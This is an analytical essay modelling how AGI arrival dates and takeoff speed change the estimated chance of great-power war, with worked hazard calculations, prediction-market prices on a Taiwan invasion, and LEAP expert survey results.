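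Other writers have also shortened their timelines. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported for Defense One on November 19 that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development.

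The economist Karthik Tadepalli disagrees in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). His main objection is that METR studied how much AI speeds up AI research, which doesn't show that automated AI research would soon produce experts in every other field. Progress in those fields might depend on data that is slow to collect. He also thinks extra computing power for experiments explains a good part of Anthropic's acceleration.

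Tadepalli is also skeptical of very large estimates of how much AI speeds up each researcher. He calculates that if AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its frontier models. OpenAI asked its researchers about similar trade-offs, and their answers imply a speedup of only about 1.3 times. If he is right, the date when AI takes over AI research could be a poor guide to when AI transforms military power.

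### How accurate have forecasters been?

LEAP's panel made its forecasts before METR's report, and there is other evidence that its members tend to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd, who is a member of the panel, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The leaders' predictions for the next six months would have been fairly accurate if a reader had allowed six to 18 months for them to come true.

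Todd's forecasts were faster than most, but several were still far too slow. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but they reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

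Forecasters have underestimated some AI developments but not all. Todd notes that most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. The median forecast was also about right on a test of AI research tasks, but 20 percentage points too low on a test of cybersecurity.

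This record is a good reason to move LEAP's dates earlier, but it doesn't show how far. Benchmark scores and revenue are easier to measure than the ability to do almost every office job, and part of the panel's definition depends on cost. Forecasters may also have corrected some of the error already. Todd says he wrongly assumed progress would fall partway back to its older, slower trend, but had stopped assuming this by the end of 2025. Someone who thinks the panel's dates are still too late should give AGI by 2050 a probability well above 40%, and someone who accepts the November forecasts might choose 90% or more.

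### From a timeline to a chance of war

To begin with, assume that if AGI arrives by the end of 2050, the whole four-year window falls within the forecast period. The illustrative chance of war is then 33.0% with AGI and 21.3% without it. With a 40% chance of AGI by 2050:

0.4 × 33.0% + 0.6 × 21.3% = 26.0%

With a 90% chance of AGI by 2050, the total chance of war is 31.8%. Each extra 10 points on AGI by 2050 adds only about 1.2 points to the chance of war, because even certainty that AGI will arrive adds less than 12. Timelines matter more if the window is more dangerous. If the risk of war during the window is 10% a year, the two totals are 30.8% and 42.7%, so the same disagreement about AGI changes the total by 12 points instead of six.

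Some windows extend past the end of the period, and counting only the years inside it lowers the risk from late arrivals. If AGI arrives at the end of 2050, only two window years count, and the chance of war is 27.4%. Because the window opens before AGI arrives, an arrival at the end of 2051 also raises the chance of war by 2050 to 24.4%. The integral should therefore run to two years past H, and only later arrivals should be treated as having no effect.

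These two corrections nearly cancel for the LEAP experts. Spreading arrivals evenly within each range of dates gives a total of 25.9%, compared with 26.0% before. The correction is larger for someone who expects AGI very soon, because some of the window may already be in the past. If AGI arrives at the end of 2027, the window opened at the end of 2025, and the chance of war from now to the end of 2050 is 30.2%. For an illustrative forecaster who puts 50% on AGI in 2027, spreads another 40% evenly over 2028 to 2050, and leaves 10% for no AGI, the total is 29.6% instead of 31.8%. The total is lower because part of the window has already passed without a great-power war, not because this forecaster thinks AGI is less dangerous.

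AGI timelines affect shorter forecasts proportionally more. With arrivals again spread evenly within each range, the LEAP experts' dates give a 4.7% chance of war by the end of 2030, slightly above the 3.9% baseline. Alexander's dates give 7.7%, and Metaculus's give 9.6%. Disagreement about when AGI will arrive can therefore, on its own, double the estimated risk over the next four years.

### Adding takeoff speed

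Takeoff speed is a second unknown, and the same method works with a branch for each combination of date and speed. Suppose half of takeoffs are fast and the other half have the usual excess hazard of 0.16. If a fast takeoff doubles the excess hazard to 0.32, the cumulative hazard to 2050 is 0.56 and the chance of war is 42.9%. Averaging this with 33.0% gives 37.9% for futures with AGI. A 40% chance of AGI by 2050 then gives:

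0.4 × 37.9% + 0.6 × 21.3% = 28.0%

If a fast takeoff instead halves the excess hazard, because rivals have little time to respond, the chance of war in a fast takeoff is 27.4%. The table gives the totals.

| Effect of fast takeoff on excess hazard | 40% chance of AGI by 2050 | 90% chance of AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles it | 28.0% | 36.3% |
| No effect | 26.0% | 31.8% |
| Halves it | 24.9% | 29.3% |

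The argument about speed changes the total risk of war by about three points for someone who doubts that AGI will arrive by 2050, so they can mostly ignore it. For someone who thinks AGI is 90% likely by then, it changes the total by seven points.

Published forecasts of takeoff speed are much vaguer than an even split between fast and slow. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimates the length of two gaps. The first runs from AGI to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He thinks there is a 25% chance that it lasts less than a year, 50% less than four years and 75% less than ten. The second ends with AI that could produce a century of technological progress in one year if given control of resources such as labs and factories. His corresponding figures are two, ten and 50 years.

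These gaps can be fed into the earlier model in which a long takeoff gives states time to make concessions and a very short one gives rivals no time to attack. That requires treating the gap as the length of the window. Using the middle of each of Alexander's first three ranges, and no added risk for the longest quarter, the calculation for the gap to genius-level AI is:

| Gap to genius-level AI | Length used | Chance of war by end of 2050 |
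|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 6 months | 28.1% |
| 1 to 4 years | 2.5 years | 33.9% |
| 4 to 10 years | 7 years | 28.8% |
| Over 10 years | 12 years or more | 21.3% |

Each row has a 25% probability, so the chance of war is 28.1% if AGI arrives early enough for the whole window to fall before 2050. The same calculation gives 26.1% for the gap to century-a-year AI. Both are well below the 33.0% for a window that always lasts four years, mainly because Alexander gives substantial weight to takeoffs slow enough to add no risk in this model. The same forecast would produce a higher number in a model where slow takeoffs also add risk.

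On Metaculus, 357 forecasters give a median of 28.1 months from a weaker form of AGI to superintelligence, with quartiles of about eight months and almost ten years. The median is close to about 2.4 years, the most dangerous length in the earlier model, but most of the probability lies far from it. Using 28 months for every history would therefore overstate the risk.

### Why date and speed may go together

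The simplest simulation draws the arrival date and the takeoff speed separately, but the two probably share some causes. Alexander's main argument for early AGI, that AI will speed up AI research, is also his argument for a fast takeoff. He thinks some obstacles that could delay AGI, such as a shortage of computing power or a basic limit of current methods, could also slow progress afterwards. On this view, early AGI would usually be followed by a fast takeoff, and late AGI by a slow one.

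AGI might also arrive late and then improve very quickly. This could happen if it needs one missing idea that nobody finds until the 2040s, when there might be vastly more computing power than today.

Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and another 40% chance of arriving between 2050 and 2100. If 80% of the early takeoffs are fast but only 20% of the late ones are, half of all takeoffs are still fast. Compared with a case where takeoff speed doesn't depend on arrival date, the chance of war by 2050 rises from 28.0% to 29.2% if fast takeoff doubles the excess hazard, and falls from 24.9% to 24.2% if fast takeoff halves it. The correlation affects the result because the forecast ends in 2050, so it includes most of the fast takeoffs and leaves out most of the slow ones.

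A simulation can account for the link between AGI's arrival date and its speed of development by drawing the speed from a probability distribution that depends on the date. A better method is to draw a value for their shared cause, such as how strongly AI accelerates AI research, and calculate both from it. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) does this, using a single model for timelines and takeoff. A war model built on its simulated histories would preserve the relationship between date and speed.

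### Errors in the averaging

Using only the median date can make the estimate too high or too low. Alexander's median for AGI is 2034, so the illustrative window would not open until the end of 2032, and the chance of war by the end of 2030 would be the 3.9% baseline. His full distribution gives 7.7%, because it includes a 25% chance of AGI by 2027. The Metaculus median of November 2030 makes the estimate too high. It puts just over two years of the window before the end of 2030, which gives 11.8%, compared with 9.6% from the full distribution. About half of the probability in that distribution is on later dates, and many of those windows would open after 2030 or only shortly before.

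Averaging hazards instead of probabilities overstates the chance of war whenever the hazard differs between possible futures. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, with cumulative hazards of 0.04 and 0.44. Their chances of war are 3.9% and 35.6%, which average 19.8%. Averaging the hazards first gives 0.24, which converts to a 21.3% chance of war. As with adding up yearly rates, the estimate is too high because some of the hazard in the riskier world falls on histories that have already had a war.

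This error is roughly half the variance of the cumulative hazard times the chance of peace. In the two-world case, that is 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.79, or about 1.6 percentage points. In the main example, with a 40% chance of AGI, the cumulative hazards are 0.24 and 0.40, and averaging them gives a 26.2% chance of war instead of 26.0%. The error becomes serious when the baseline is uncertain and the period is long. Averaging Stephen Clare's two rates to get 0.96% a year would give a 52% chance of war by 2100, compared with the 45% he got by keeping his hypotheses separate.

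Leaving out the chance that AGI never arrives gives too much weight to the window. Reading the LEAP median as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 raises the illustrative total from 26.0% to 27.2%, and treating AGI as certain by then raises it to 33.0%. Forecasts often list the chance that AGI never arrives separately from the dates, or in a small entry at the end. At one point in 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of July 2032, with 1.4% on dates after 2199. In the LEAP forecast, the chance that AGI has not arrived by 2100 is 20%, and leaving it out moves the median about eight years earlier.

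A forecast can also leave out futures in which governments or companies slow AI down. The AI Futures Project's August forecasts are for progress as fast as is technically feasible, and those of Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose there is a 50% chance of AGI by some date without a slowdown, and a 30% chance of a slowdown that would prevent AGI by then. The overall chance of AGI by that date is then 0.7 × 50%, or 35%. A modeller who used 50% would be ignoring the slowdown futures, in which the rate of war might also differ from the ordinary baseline.

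### How averaging flattens the window

In any single future with AGI, the illustrative rate of war jumps to 5% for four years. Averaged over many possible arrival dates, the jump becomes a low, wide hump. The average rate in a given year is:

Average rate = 1% + 4% × P(that year falls in the window)

A moment falls in the four-year window if AGI arrives within two years before or after it. Under the LEAP experts' timeline, AGI has about a 1.8% chance of arriving in any one year of the 2040s, so a given moment has about a 7% chance of falling in the window. Averaged across possible futures, the rate of war is then just under 1.3% a year, though no single future in the model has that rate. The table compares this timeline with the much shorter one on Metaculus, again with arrivals spread evenly within the published ranges and none before the end of 2026.

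| Date | LEAP experts | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 1.2% a year | 3.0% a year |
| End of 2030 | 1.2% a year | 2.1% a year |
| End of 2034 | 1.2% a year | 1.7% a year |

The hump has the same total area as the average window, so spreading the hazard out doesn't remove any of it, except for any part that falls outside the forecast period. But a reader who saw only the LEAP column could easily conclude that AGI hardly affects the risk of war, even though the model assumes that AGI multiplies the yearly rate by five.

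The height of the hump therefore depends on both how dangerous the window is and how precisely forecasters can date it. A window with a 5% rate produces a hump of about 0.3 points in the 2040s under LEAP's wide range of dates. A window with a rate of only 1.6% would produce a hump about twice as high, 0.6 points, for someone certain of the date. Forecasters could thus be very concerned about AGI even if their yearly war forecasts show no visible spike.

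Adding up the hazard under the hump would also repeat the error of averaging hazards, because the curve gives every future the same weight in every year. To get the right total, a modeller has to weight each future by its chance of having stayed at peace until that year. Futures with an early window then count for less in later years, because more of them have already had a war. The weighted curve gradually falls slightly below the simple average and gives exactly the same answer as averaging the probabilities.

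The hump also changes as forecasters learn more about when AGI will arrive. If it became clear that AGI would arrive at the end of 2030, the average rate at the end of 2029 would rise to 5%, and the rate in the late 2030s would fall to 1%. Forecasts of war over the next few years could then rise sharply even if nobody's view of relations between the great powers had changed.

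## Wars that come before AGI and change when it arrives

The averaging formula accounts for AGI's effect on the risk of war but assumes that war doesn't affect when AGI arrives. This assumption fails if a war comes first. A war over Taiwan could delay AGI by years by cutting off the chips needed to develop it. It could also speed up AGI's arrival by frightening a government into starting a crash programme.

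Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, list many ways a war could delay AGI. Fighting could destroy data centres, power stations, chip factories or the few sites that make chipmaking equipment. It could also halt shipping, scare off investors, divert chips to the military, or kill or scatter researchers, many of whom live around San Francisco and London. Even a bloodless Chinese takeover of Taiwan would probably stop production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made all of the most advanced AI chips when they wrote. Its chairman, Mark Liu, said that "nobody can control TSMC by force", because its factories need constant contact with foreign suppliers.

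Estimates of the delay vary widely. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other firms would take 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that global microprocessor output would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. A commenter expects a smaller slowdown than a 2022 report predicted, partly because TSMC's Arizona factory is already operating.

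The same post describes how a war could speed up AI. American or Chinese leaders might realise during the fighting how much AGI matters and start secret state projects, though they might also attack each other's chip factories and data centres, which could delay AGI. In December 2025 a play-money market, *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, gave an 18% chance that military research would outweigh the damage to chip supply. Very few people had bet on it, so the figure is very weak evidence.

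A war could also change which country leads in AI. The United States might keep much of its lead, because China also relies on Taiwanese chips and would lose access to American ones. But a commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* suggests that China could end up with about as much computing power as the United States. If so, the motive for preventive war would be weaker, because neither country would expect the other to dominate it soon. But neither would have enough of a lead to slow down for safety work.

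### Which comes first?

War and AGI are competing events, meaning that whichever comes first changes the odds of the other. Suppose, for illustration, that war has a constant rate of 1% a year and AGI a constant rate of 5% a year until one of them happens. In any short interval dt, the chance of war is 0.01 dt and the chance of AGI is 0.05 dt. If one of them happens in that interval, it is war with probability:

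0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05) = 1/6

The ratio is the same in every interval, so war comes first with probability 1/6 overall. The chance that war or AGI happens within the 24 years to the end of 2050 is 1 − exp(−0.06 × 24), or 76.3%. War comes first in a sixth of those cases, which is 12.7% of all cases, and AGI comes first in 63.6% of all cases. In the remaining 23.7%, neither has happened by then.

The 21.3% chance of war by 2050 includes some wars that would start after AGI had arrived, too late to delay it. People often mistake this figure for the chance that war disrupts AGI, which is lower.

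If war had no effect on AI, AGI would have a 69.9% chance of arriving by 2050 at these rates. The chance would be 65.3% if a war cut AGI's annual rate from 5% to 1%, and 72.7% if a war doubled it to 10%. War doesn't change the overall timeline much here because it rarely comes before AGI. The effect would be far larger if war were as likely as some Taiwan markets imply.

### The case that Taiwan comes first

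Forecasters who include a war with China usually assume it would be about AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that one could easily start for other reasons, before either government takes AGI seriously. China is building invasion barges and practising landings with civilian ferries. Its armed forces reportedly want to be ready for a war over Taiwan by 2027, and its leaders may think they have only a few years before slower growth and a demographic crisis weaken their position.

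In early 2026, the post quoted prices of 22% for an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% for one before 2030 on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. Its author thought the 22% was a bit high and had bet against it. By May 2026, Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* had fallen to 32%. On July 29, 2026, Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* showed 13% on Polymarket, where people bet real money. In November 2025, the Metaculus question *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) had a forecast of 10% for an invasion before 2028.

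The table converts each price to a constant yearly rate over the period it covers.

| Source | Date | Event | Chance | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus (casens) | November 2025 | Full-scale invasion before 2028 | 10% | 5% |
| Manifold, quoted in the post | Early 2026 | Invasion before 2030 | 37% | about 12% |
| Manifold | May 2026 | Full-scale invasion before 2030 | 32% | 11% |
| Polymarket (Orrery) | July 2026 | Offensive to take any inhabited territory by the end of 2027 | 13% | 10% |

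These events differ. Polymarket would count the seizure of one small inhabited island, so its price should be higher than the price of a market on a full-scale invasion over the same period. None of the four clearly covers a blockade, which could also stop chip exports. Ninety forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a full blockade at 40% by 2030 and 70% by 2035.

Prices for unlikely events may also be wrong. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that when a careless or dishonest bettor puts one dollar on a 5% event, someone else has to put up $19 to correct the price. They add that people are less willing to do this when the payout is far off and they could earn about 5% a year in interest instead. A rate of 10% a year is therefore probably close to the top of the plausible range.

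American officials are less worried about the next year than these prices suggest. *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (The Straits Times, October 1, 2026) reports that they think an invasion before 2028 is unlikely. Anti-corruption campaigns have hindered China's military readiness, and Beijing hopes for a better result in Taiwan's 2028 election. China may consider force after that if the pro-independence Democratic Progressive Party wins again. If they are right, the risk of an invasion is low through 2027 and could then rise, which leaves more time for AGI to arrive before a war.

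Whether an invasion of Taiwan is likely to come before AGI depends mostly on the AI timeline. The table uses constant invasion rates of 5% and 10% a year. It also uses a constant rate of AGI arrival, set to give a 50% chance of AGI by each median date.

| Median date for AGI | Invasion first, at 5% a year | Invasion first, at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 13% | 22% |
| End of 2030 | 22% | 37% |
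| End of 2040 | 50% | 67% |
| End of 2058 | 70% | 82% |

The last two rows probably overstate the chance of invasion, because they extend prices for the next few years over several decades.

The post relied on a model that, with one forecaster's median settings, put fully automated coding in 2031 and superintelligence in 2034. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project objected in the comments that this misrepresented his own dates, which were earlier, and the author revised the text. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder has since moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the group has forecast even earlier dates after that. For someone who accepts those forecasts, AGI is likely to come before an invasion, but a 10% or 20% chance that it doesn't is still too large to leave out.

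An invasion of Taiwan would be a great-power war only if the United States or another great power fought China directly on a large scale. In 2021, six superforecasters cited by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a median 75% chance that the United States would try to sink Chinese ships if China invaded. Combined with an invasion rate of 10% a year, that gives a rate of 7.5% a year for such an attempt, which is higher than the illustrative rate inside the AGI window. Some clashes would stop well short of large-scale fighting, but anyone who believes the market prices should still use a baseline well above 1% for the next few years.

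### A 2023 forecast that included war

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders included war in an AI timeline they wrote for an essay contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They estimated the chance that, by 2043, AI would do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at or below the cost of human labor. They multiplied the probabilities of ten steps, each conditional on the earlier ones, and got 0.4%.

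"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" puts the chance of nuclear war between great powers by 2043 at 10%, and the chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past that year at 70%. That gives a 7% chance of delay, which would multiply the chance of AGI by 0.93. The paper's final calculation reduces the chance of AGI further because it covers other wars, above all a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. It uses a 40% chance of severe war and about a 75% chance that such a war would cause enough delay, which gives a 30% chance that war derails AGI and a factor of 0.70.

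Their 40% estimate already allows for AI's effect on war. Without it, they leaned towards about 30% for an attack on Taiwan and 10% for a global war, though the two may overlap. They then raised their estimate substantially, because a country about to lose its exports and military power to a rival's AGI would have more reason to attack.

AI progress since 2023 has made their overall forecast far too low. Of the ten steps in it, they gave inventing the algorithms a 60% chance, making AI learn faster than people 40%, and running it for less than $25 an hour 16%. Treating all three as certain raises the forecast to 10.4%, even with their doubts about robots, chip production, regulation and disasters unchanged. Even the cautious LEAP experts give AGI about a 20% chance by 2039, although their definition leaves out physical work.

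Shorter timelines also lower the chance that a severe war comes before AGI. A 40% chance of such a war by 2042 works out to about 2.6% a year. At that rate, if AGI is four years away, the chance that the war comes first is about 10%.

### How AGI can look peaceful

When war can stop AGI, the futures in which AGI arrives are disproportionately ones that had no war. Suppose war has a 10% chance this decade and prevents AGI for the rest of it. If there is no war, AGI arrives with probability 50%, and it has no effect on war. Out of 1,000 possible histories, the expected numbers are:

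| | AGI arrives | No AGI |
|---|---|---|
| War | 0 | 100 |
| No war | 450 | 450 |

The probability of war is 0/450, or zero, given AGI and 100/550, or 18.2%, given no AGI. The whole difference comes from war preventing AGI, but a reader who saw only these two figures might conclude that AGI prevents war.

If war instead triggered a state programme that always produced AGI within the decade, 100 histories would have both war and AGI, 450 only AGI and 450 neither. The probability of war would then be 18.2% given AGI and zero given no AGI, so AGI would seem to make war much more likely even though it still had no effect on it.

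Both sets of figures average to the correct 10% if the modeller uses the matching chance of AGI. The average is wrong if the modeller updates the AI timeline but keeps the old conditional figures. In the first case, suppose a breakthrough makes AGI certain unless there is a war. The chance of AGI rises from 45% to 90%, and the old figures now give a 1.8% chance of war (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 18.2%). The true chance is still 10%, because the breakthrough didn't make war any more or less likely. But the chance of war given no AGI has risen from 18.2% to 100%, since only a war can now prevent AGI.

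### Observed and imposed dates

"How likely is war if AGI arrives in 2034?" can mean either how likely war is in the futures where AGI turns out to arrive then, or how likely war would be if someone could set that date and change nothing else. Researchers in causal inference write the first as the ordinary conditional probability P(war | T = 8) and the second as P(war | do(T = 8)), where T is the number of years from the end of 2026 until AGI arrives.

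In the illustrative window model, setting AGI's arrival at the end of 2034 gives the usual 33.0% chance of war by the end of 2050, including a 14.8% chance of war before AGI arrives. But if any earlier war would have stopped AGI, observing its arrival in 2034 rules those wars out. The remaining hazard is two window years at 5% and 14 years at 1%, a total of 0.24, so the chance of war is 21.3%. This happens to equal the chance over the full 24 years with no window, even though the model assumes that AGI makes war more likely.

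Both figures are valid, but they suit different purposes. A forecaster averaging over possible outcomes needs the observed figure and the probability that AGI arrives at that time. A government deciding whether to speed up or slow down AI needs the imposed figure. Panel forecasts of war given rapid AI progress are closer to the observed kind, unless panelists are told to ignore what rapid progress implies about earlier wars.

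An estimate that imposes a date for AGI also needs to specify how that date is brought about. Two countries might delay AGI to 2040 by agreement, building trust as they did so, or one might delay it by bombing the other's data centres. The chance of war afterwards would surely differ, even though AGI arrives in 2040 either way.

### Causes that war and AGI share

War and AGI can be correlated even if neither affects the other. Hostility between the United States and China could lead both countries to race for AGI and make them more likely to fight over Taiwan. Suppose, for illustration, that high and low hostility are equally likely. With high hostility, AGI has a 70% chance of arriving within the period and war has a 20% chance of occurring. With low hostility, the chances are 30% for AGI and 5% for war. Suppose also that war and AGI are independent at each level of hostility.

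AGI then has a 50% chance overall, and 70% of the futures that contain it are hostile. The probability of war is 15.5% given AGI (0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 5%) and 9.5% given no AGI. Yet either imposing or preventing AGI would leave the chance of war at 12.5%. To remove the false effect of AGI, a modeller can compare futures with and without it at the same level of hostility, then average the results using the overall odds of each level.

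Hostility could also slow AI, for instance if the United States stopped selling chips to China. Because hostility also makes war more likely, AGI would then look safer than it is. War itself can delay AGI too. These influences may partly cancel, so a forecast that gives the same chance of war with and without AGI doesn't establish that AGI has no effect.

### Letting war move the arrival date

A modeller can handle all of this by simulating war and AI progress together:

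1. Draw the shared causes, such as the level of US–China hostility.
2. Draw the date on which AGI would arrive in peacetime, using odds that fit those causes.
3. Move forward one month at a time, setting the rates of great-power war and of a smaller war over Taiwan according to hostility and how close AGI is.
4. If a war breaks out, draw its effect on AI, which could be a delay, a speedup or neither, and move the arrival date.
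5. Record what happened and when, then repeat thousands of times.

To study an imposed date, the modeller runs the simulation again with that date fixed and the shared causes drawn as before.

A simple case can be solved exactly. Suppose that in peacetime AGI has a 40% chance of arriving at the end of 2034 and otherwise doesn't arrive by 2050. Suppose also that the usual window applies and that any great-power war before 2034 stops AGI.

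| Outcome | Probability | Chance of war by end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives in 2034 | 34.1% | 21.3% |
| No AGI by 2050 | 65.9% | 28.4% |
| All futures | 100% | 26.0% |

War is now less likely given AGI than given no AGI, even though AGI raises the risk of war in the model. The total probability is still 26.0%, the same as under the one-way formula, because it covers only the first great-power war, and that war can affect AGI only after the war has begun.

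The one-way formula therefore still gives the right total for a peacetime timeline, if great-power war is the only kind of war that can move it. If the timeline already allows for war, the total is wrong, and combining the 34.1% with the imposed figures of 33.0% and 21.3% gives 25.3%, which is slightly too low. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) comes close to a peacetime timeline, because its forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. A forecast of when AGI will actually arrive should already include the risk of a war that delays it.

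Smaller wars can change the total, because a great-power war could still follow. Suppose China takes Taiwan in 2027 without fighting the United States, and the loss of chips delays AGI by either 20 months or 15 years. If nothing else changes, the chance of great-power war is:

| Peacetime date for AGI | War by | No delay | 20 months | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2030 | End of 2030 | 11.3% | 5.2% | 3.9% |
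| End of 2030 | End of 2050 | 33.0% | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| End of 2040 | End of 2050 | 33.0% | 33.0% | 21.3% |

The delay lowers the estimate only when it pushes some of the dangerous window past the end of the forecast. An invasion would probably also make the great powers more hostile to each other. If the invasion doubled the baseline rate to 2% from the end of 2027, the estimate in the last row would rise from 21.3% to 37.5%, which is higher than the estimate with no invasion and AGI arriving on time.

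## Expert forecasts made under stated speeds of AI progress

Most of the conditional probabilities so far come from invented hazard rates. Researchers can also ask experts directly how likely a disaster is under slow AI progress and under fast progress. Surveys of AI risk often don't specify how fast AI progresses. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged risks "under current trajectories", and each may have had a different trajectory in mind.

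LEAP, the expert panel behind some of the AGI dates used earlier, has asked about global catastrophes under stated speeds of AI progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who explain their forecasts in writing. LEAP also surveys superforecasters and the public.

### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

In LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, panelists estimated the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause, and the chance of one caused by AI, under two scenarios for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a global catastrophe as one in which more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die within it. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or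 surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

The table gives the median expert's estimate of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe. The estimates in the last column were made without assuming any scenario and come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio | No stated scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
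| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 5% |

The institute reports that rapid progress makes a catastrophe roughly five times as likely as slow progress does. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is about twelve. The ratio probably falls after 2030 because the scenarios describe AI only in that year. A world with slow progress until then could still get AGI in 2035, so the later slow-progress forecasts include many futures with very capable AI. The 2030 ratio is also sensitive to small changes in the forecasts, since a slow-progress median of 0.2% instead of 0.08% would cut it to five.

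Under rapid progress, the medians correspond to about 0.2% a year from mid-2026 to 2050 and about 0.1% a year for the rest of the century. They show no sign of the burst of danger around 2030 that the window model would predict. But separate medians can hide a pattern that individual panelists expect, and the danger from AI itself could follow a different course from the danger of war.

None of these figures is a forecast of war. An event counts as a catastrophe only if it kills more than 800 million people, about 50 times the battle deaths of the Second World War, so almost any great-power war except a very large nuclear one would fall below the threshold. An engineered pandemic could exceed it without any fighting.

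The median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause, including a nuclear war of that size, at 15% by 2100 under rapid progress. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one. Given AI risks of 10% and 2% respectively, these shares imply a risk of about 5% from all other causes in both scenarios.

Panelists disagree about what counts as an AI catastrophe, so their forecasts don't show that they expect rapid AI progress to have no effect on the risk of nuclear war. Some think AI is becoming so involved in every path to disaster that they can hardly imagine one without it. They would presumably count a nuclear war over AGI as AI-related, while panelists who see the main non-AI dangers as separate might not.

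The median expert also gives a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Panelists most often expected the cause to be critical infrastructure errors or cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. Under rapid progress, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that at least four of the ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040, up from two now. That would weaken the democratic peace, one proposed explanation for the lower rate of war since 1945.

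LEAP also ran an earlier survey on security and geopolitics, which is the more natural place for questions about conflict between states.

### How likely is rapid progress?

Averaging the two scenarios requires a probability for each, which LEAP doesn't quite provide. In 2025 it described slow, moderate and rapid progress, then asked what percentage of panelists would choose each at the end of 2030 as the best match for actual progress. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that the average expert expected 23% to choose rapid. The institute first reported such answers as probabilities, then corrected its wording after criticism.

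The forum post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that a forecast of how a panel will vote differs from the probability of rapid progress. For example, two people could both answer 23% for different reasons. One is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" anyway. The other sees a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that every panelist chooses "rapid".

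According to a 2025 forum post, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey has a major flaw because even its slow scenario describes AGI or something close to it. Panelists choose the scenario that matches best, so a world with much slower progress than the slow scenario describes would still count as slow. But a panelist who took the description literally might overestimate the risk in the slow scenario.

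As a rough consistency check, suppose slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities. The median forecasts with no stated scenario would then imply a 24% chance of rapid progress using the 2030 row, 25% using the 2050 row and 38% using the 2100 row. Under that assumption, a single consistent forecaster's figures would imply the same chance in every row, but a panel's medians can differ because the middle answer to each question can come from a different person, and because moderate progress is also possible.

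These weights look low after the AI progress of the past six months. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecasts might give rapid progress a 70% chance. Combined with the panel's conditional figures, that gives a 7.6% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100, compared with the panel's 5%.

### A conditional forecast of nuclear war

The closest equivalent study of war itself used forecasting conditions unrelated to AI. *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2025) reports this study, which was run by the PAX sapiens foundation and the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation. The two organisations asked 20 subject experts and professional forecasters for the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China before 2030. The combined forecast was 1.3%, close to the 1% from an earlier study with about 150 participants.

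The group then proposed and voted on events that could lead to an exchange. It chose the deployment of American nuclear weapons in the Indo-Pacific as the most important, followed by crises that might prompt such a deployment. Each participant estimated how likely each crisis was, how likely deployment was with and without that crisis, and how likely an exchange was with and without deployment. The researchers combined the answers using the geometric mean, which limits the influence of outliers. They put the results into a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that updates when the user assumes one event has happened.

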